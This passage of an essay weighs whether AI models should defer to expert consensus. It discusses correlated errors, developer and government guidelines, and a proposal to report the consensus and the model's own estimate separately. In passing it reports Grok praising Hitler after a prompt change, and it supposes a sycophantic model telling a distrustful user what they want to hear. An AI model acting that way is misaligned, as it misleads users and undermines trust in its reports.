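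The closest existing example involves cell markers in the hamstring tendon. When Zhang and Li swapped the activity of two genes, many agents kept the textbook answer and never mentioned that the data favored another gene. Since nobody enforces opinions on this topic, this looks more like reliance on prior knowledge than submission to elites.

### Experts who consult the same model

A mistake by a widely used model can reach far more people than a mistake by one expert. If 10% of doctors would get a question wrong, and their errors are independent, a patient who consults two of them will hear two wrong answers only 1% of the time. If a chatbot reliably gets the question wrong, every patient who asks it hears the same mistake, and asking again doesn't help. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that errors can be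 duplicated across conversations and gives this as one reason for Claude to be cautious before acting on its own judgment.

Consulting another company's model helps less than one might hope, because models agree with one another more than economists do and tend to make the same forecasting errors.

Scale creates another problem when the experts themselves use the model. Take the ten experts who are each right 70% of the time and all answer yes, which makes the odds 4,784 to 1 if they are independent. Now suppose that they all consult a model that is right 80% of the time, and that each adopts its answer half the time, whether it is right or wrong. Each expert is now right 75% of the time, an improvement. But their agreement gives odds of only

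[0.8 × 0.85¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.35¹⁰] / [0.2 × 0.65¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.15¹⁰] ≈ 58

to 1. The numerator is the chance that all ten answer yes if yes is correct, and the denominator is the chance if it is not. Each has one term for the case in which the model also answers yes and one for the case in which it answers no. An outsider who knew that each expert was right 75% of the time and assumed independence would calculate 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, and so overestimate the odds about a thousandfold.

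The 50% in this example is an assumption, and experts who check the model's reasoning would follow it less often when it is wrong. Still, the example shows how a model could make every specialist in a field more accurate while making their agreement far less informative. Developers then train the next model on papers these specialists publish. If that model agrees with the specialists, both may be repeating the earlier model's answer.

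Williams's critics could use this against the whole case for chatbots as allies of expertise, since experts are useful allies only if someone still checks the evidence independently. The doubts about mass persuasion in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* do little to answer this objection, because specialists consult models as part of their work and may rely on the answers. A field could preserve some independence if its experts recorded their judgments before consulting a model, just as a forecaster gets more from a model by asking for its opinion before revealing the market price.

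More independent models could also widen the range of ideas that experts consider. After AI refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, people found a different, simpler algorithm within weeks. Theorists could check that refutation, but when nobody can check a model's answer, a mistaken departure from consensus spreads as easily as a correct one.

Letting a model depart from expert consensus could also make it easier for the company that controls it to pass off a slant as the model's own judgment. A model that simply repeated the consensus would be easy to audit, because outsiders can find out what most specialists think. A commenter on the Language Log post *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) pointed out that companies control most large models and could use them for censorship, though the commenter had seen no evidence of this so far.

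### What developers and governments ask for

Anthropic wants Claude to form its own judgments but to be wary of promoting them. Claude should have calibrated beliefs even when these are "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Anthropic also condemns deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice". But it worries that Claude talks with so many people that promoting its own views could make their opinions more alike. On political topics, Claude should generally not volunteer opinions, and should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

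These instructions are compatible on most medical questions but harder to reconcile on a topic like tariffs, which divides politicians more than economists. Anthropic asks for both factual accuracy and balance on such topics. Claude could provide both by reporting what most economists expect tariffs to do to prices, then explaining why some people support tariffs anyway.

Anthropic considers it healthy to rely on an AI as people rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that their trust would change if the source became unreliable. This is close to Hardwig's view of the layman's deference to experts, with the model as the expert.

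Researchers can test whether Claude is calibrated by comparing its probabilities with later outcomes. Whether Claude has "good reason" to depart from the consensus is harder to test, because a grader who trusts the consensus will tend to mark any departure as a mistake. Independent notes titled *Claude's Constitution* describe an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence, which covers honesty, including calibration. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the company's constitution.

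OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could satisfy that description by deferring to experts or by weighing the evidence itself, as long as it was truthful about which it did. An earlier version of the Model Spec included a principle called "Seek the truth together", in which OpenAI compared the model to "a high-integrity human assistant".

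The new Spec also warns against a model privately deciding what a person "really" wants, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model should raise information that the person has overlooked and leave the decision to them. The same approach would suit disagreements with experts, although the passage is about people's wishes, not scientific facts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Tests need difficult cases too. A model's stated uncertainty can be checked against its accuracy, but a model that always defers will pass if all the questions are easy.

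xAI, the company behind Grok, tried to encourage departures from accepted opinion more directly. In July 2025 its published instructions told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line, though it later blamed a separate change that had led Grok to imitate extremist posts by users. The published line therefore may not have caused the episode. Taken literally, it asked for judgment, because the claims had to be well substantiated. But it encouraged departures in one direction only, and a model can follow such an instruction by becoming contrarian. To test for this, researchers could give Grok equally strong evidence for politically correct and politically incorrect claims and compare how far its probabilities move.

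An executive order of July 2025 required language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also required ideological neutrality and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma to avoid. The truthfulness requirement means that models should use judgment rather than defer to experts. But someone still has to decide what is true when officials and specialists disagree, and a company that wants a contract has a reason to side with the officials.

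In December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on carrying out the order. It relied largely on contract terms and on vendor documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions. Such documents can show what a company intended, but not whether its model acknowledges uncertainty when it should. An agency could test this by asking the model about studies of varying quality and checking whether its confidence matches their quality.

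### Reporting the consensus and the model's assessment separately

A model can report what experts think and how divided they are, then give its own probability and explain any difference from the experts' view. This way, it doesn't have to choose between repeating the experts and overruling them.

In 1985 a patient could have learned from such a model that most gastroenterologists blamed excess acid for duodenal ulcers, and that the model estimated a 25% chance that a newly described bacterium was the main underlying cause. The model would have cited the Perth study as the reason for its estimate and added that the study could not prove the bacterium caused ulcers. The patient would have known what a doctor was likely to recommend and what to ask about.

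Researchers could test each part of this answer separately. They could compare the model's account of the consensus with a survey of specialists, and its probability with later results. To test its reasons, they could alter the evidence it cites and see whether the gap between its view and the consensus changes. They would also build up a record of how often the model is right when it disagrees with experts, which nobody has now. About 100 settled yes-or-no disagreements would be enough to tell a 60% success rate from guessing, if the disagreements were independent.

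The proposal has several costs:

- **Double counting.** Suppose that experts give a claim 90% and the model gives it 60% after taking their opinion into account. A reader who averages the two gets 75%, which counts the experts twice.
- **Anchoring.** A model that states the consensus first may stay too close to it, as models did in Tiwari and colleagues' study when they saw the outside forecast. The developer could have the model assess the evidence before it sees the experts' view, but that takes extra computation and produces a third number to explain.
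- **Harmful choices.** A patient who hears that acid may not be the cause might stop taking a drug that heals ulcers. The model has to explain that a doubtful theory can still come with a treatment that works.
- **Selective use.** A user who distrusts doctors can quote the model's doubts and ignore everything else. A sycophantic model might even report a larger gap to such a user, so testers should check that the gap stays the same whoever asks.
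- **Invented reasons.** A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its probability, and a fluent explanation could make a poor judgment more persuasive.

Two-part answers would also be tedious on the many questions where the model and the experts agree. A developer could have the model mention a disagreement only when it is large enough to change what a sensible person would do. But then the developer decides which disagreements the public hears about, and a cautious company might set the threshold so high that the model in practice reports only the consensus.

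The threshold could instead depend on the model's record in each field, so that users see its disagreements with experts only in fields where enough of its past disagreements proved justified. To build that record, the developer would have to log the model's probabilities from the start, including those not yet shown to users, and let outside researchers score them as the disputes are settled.
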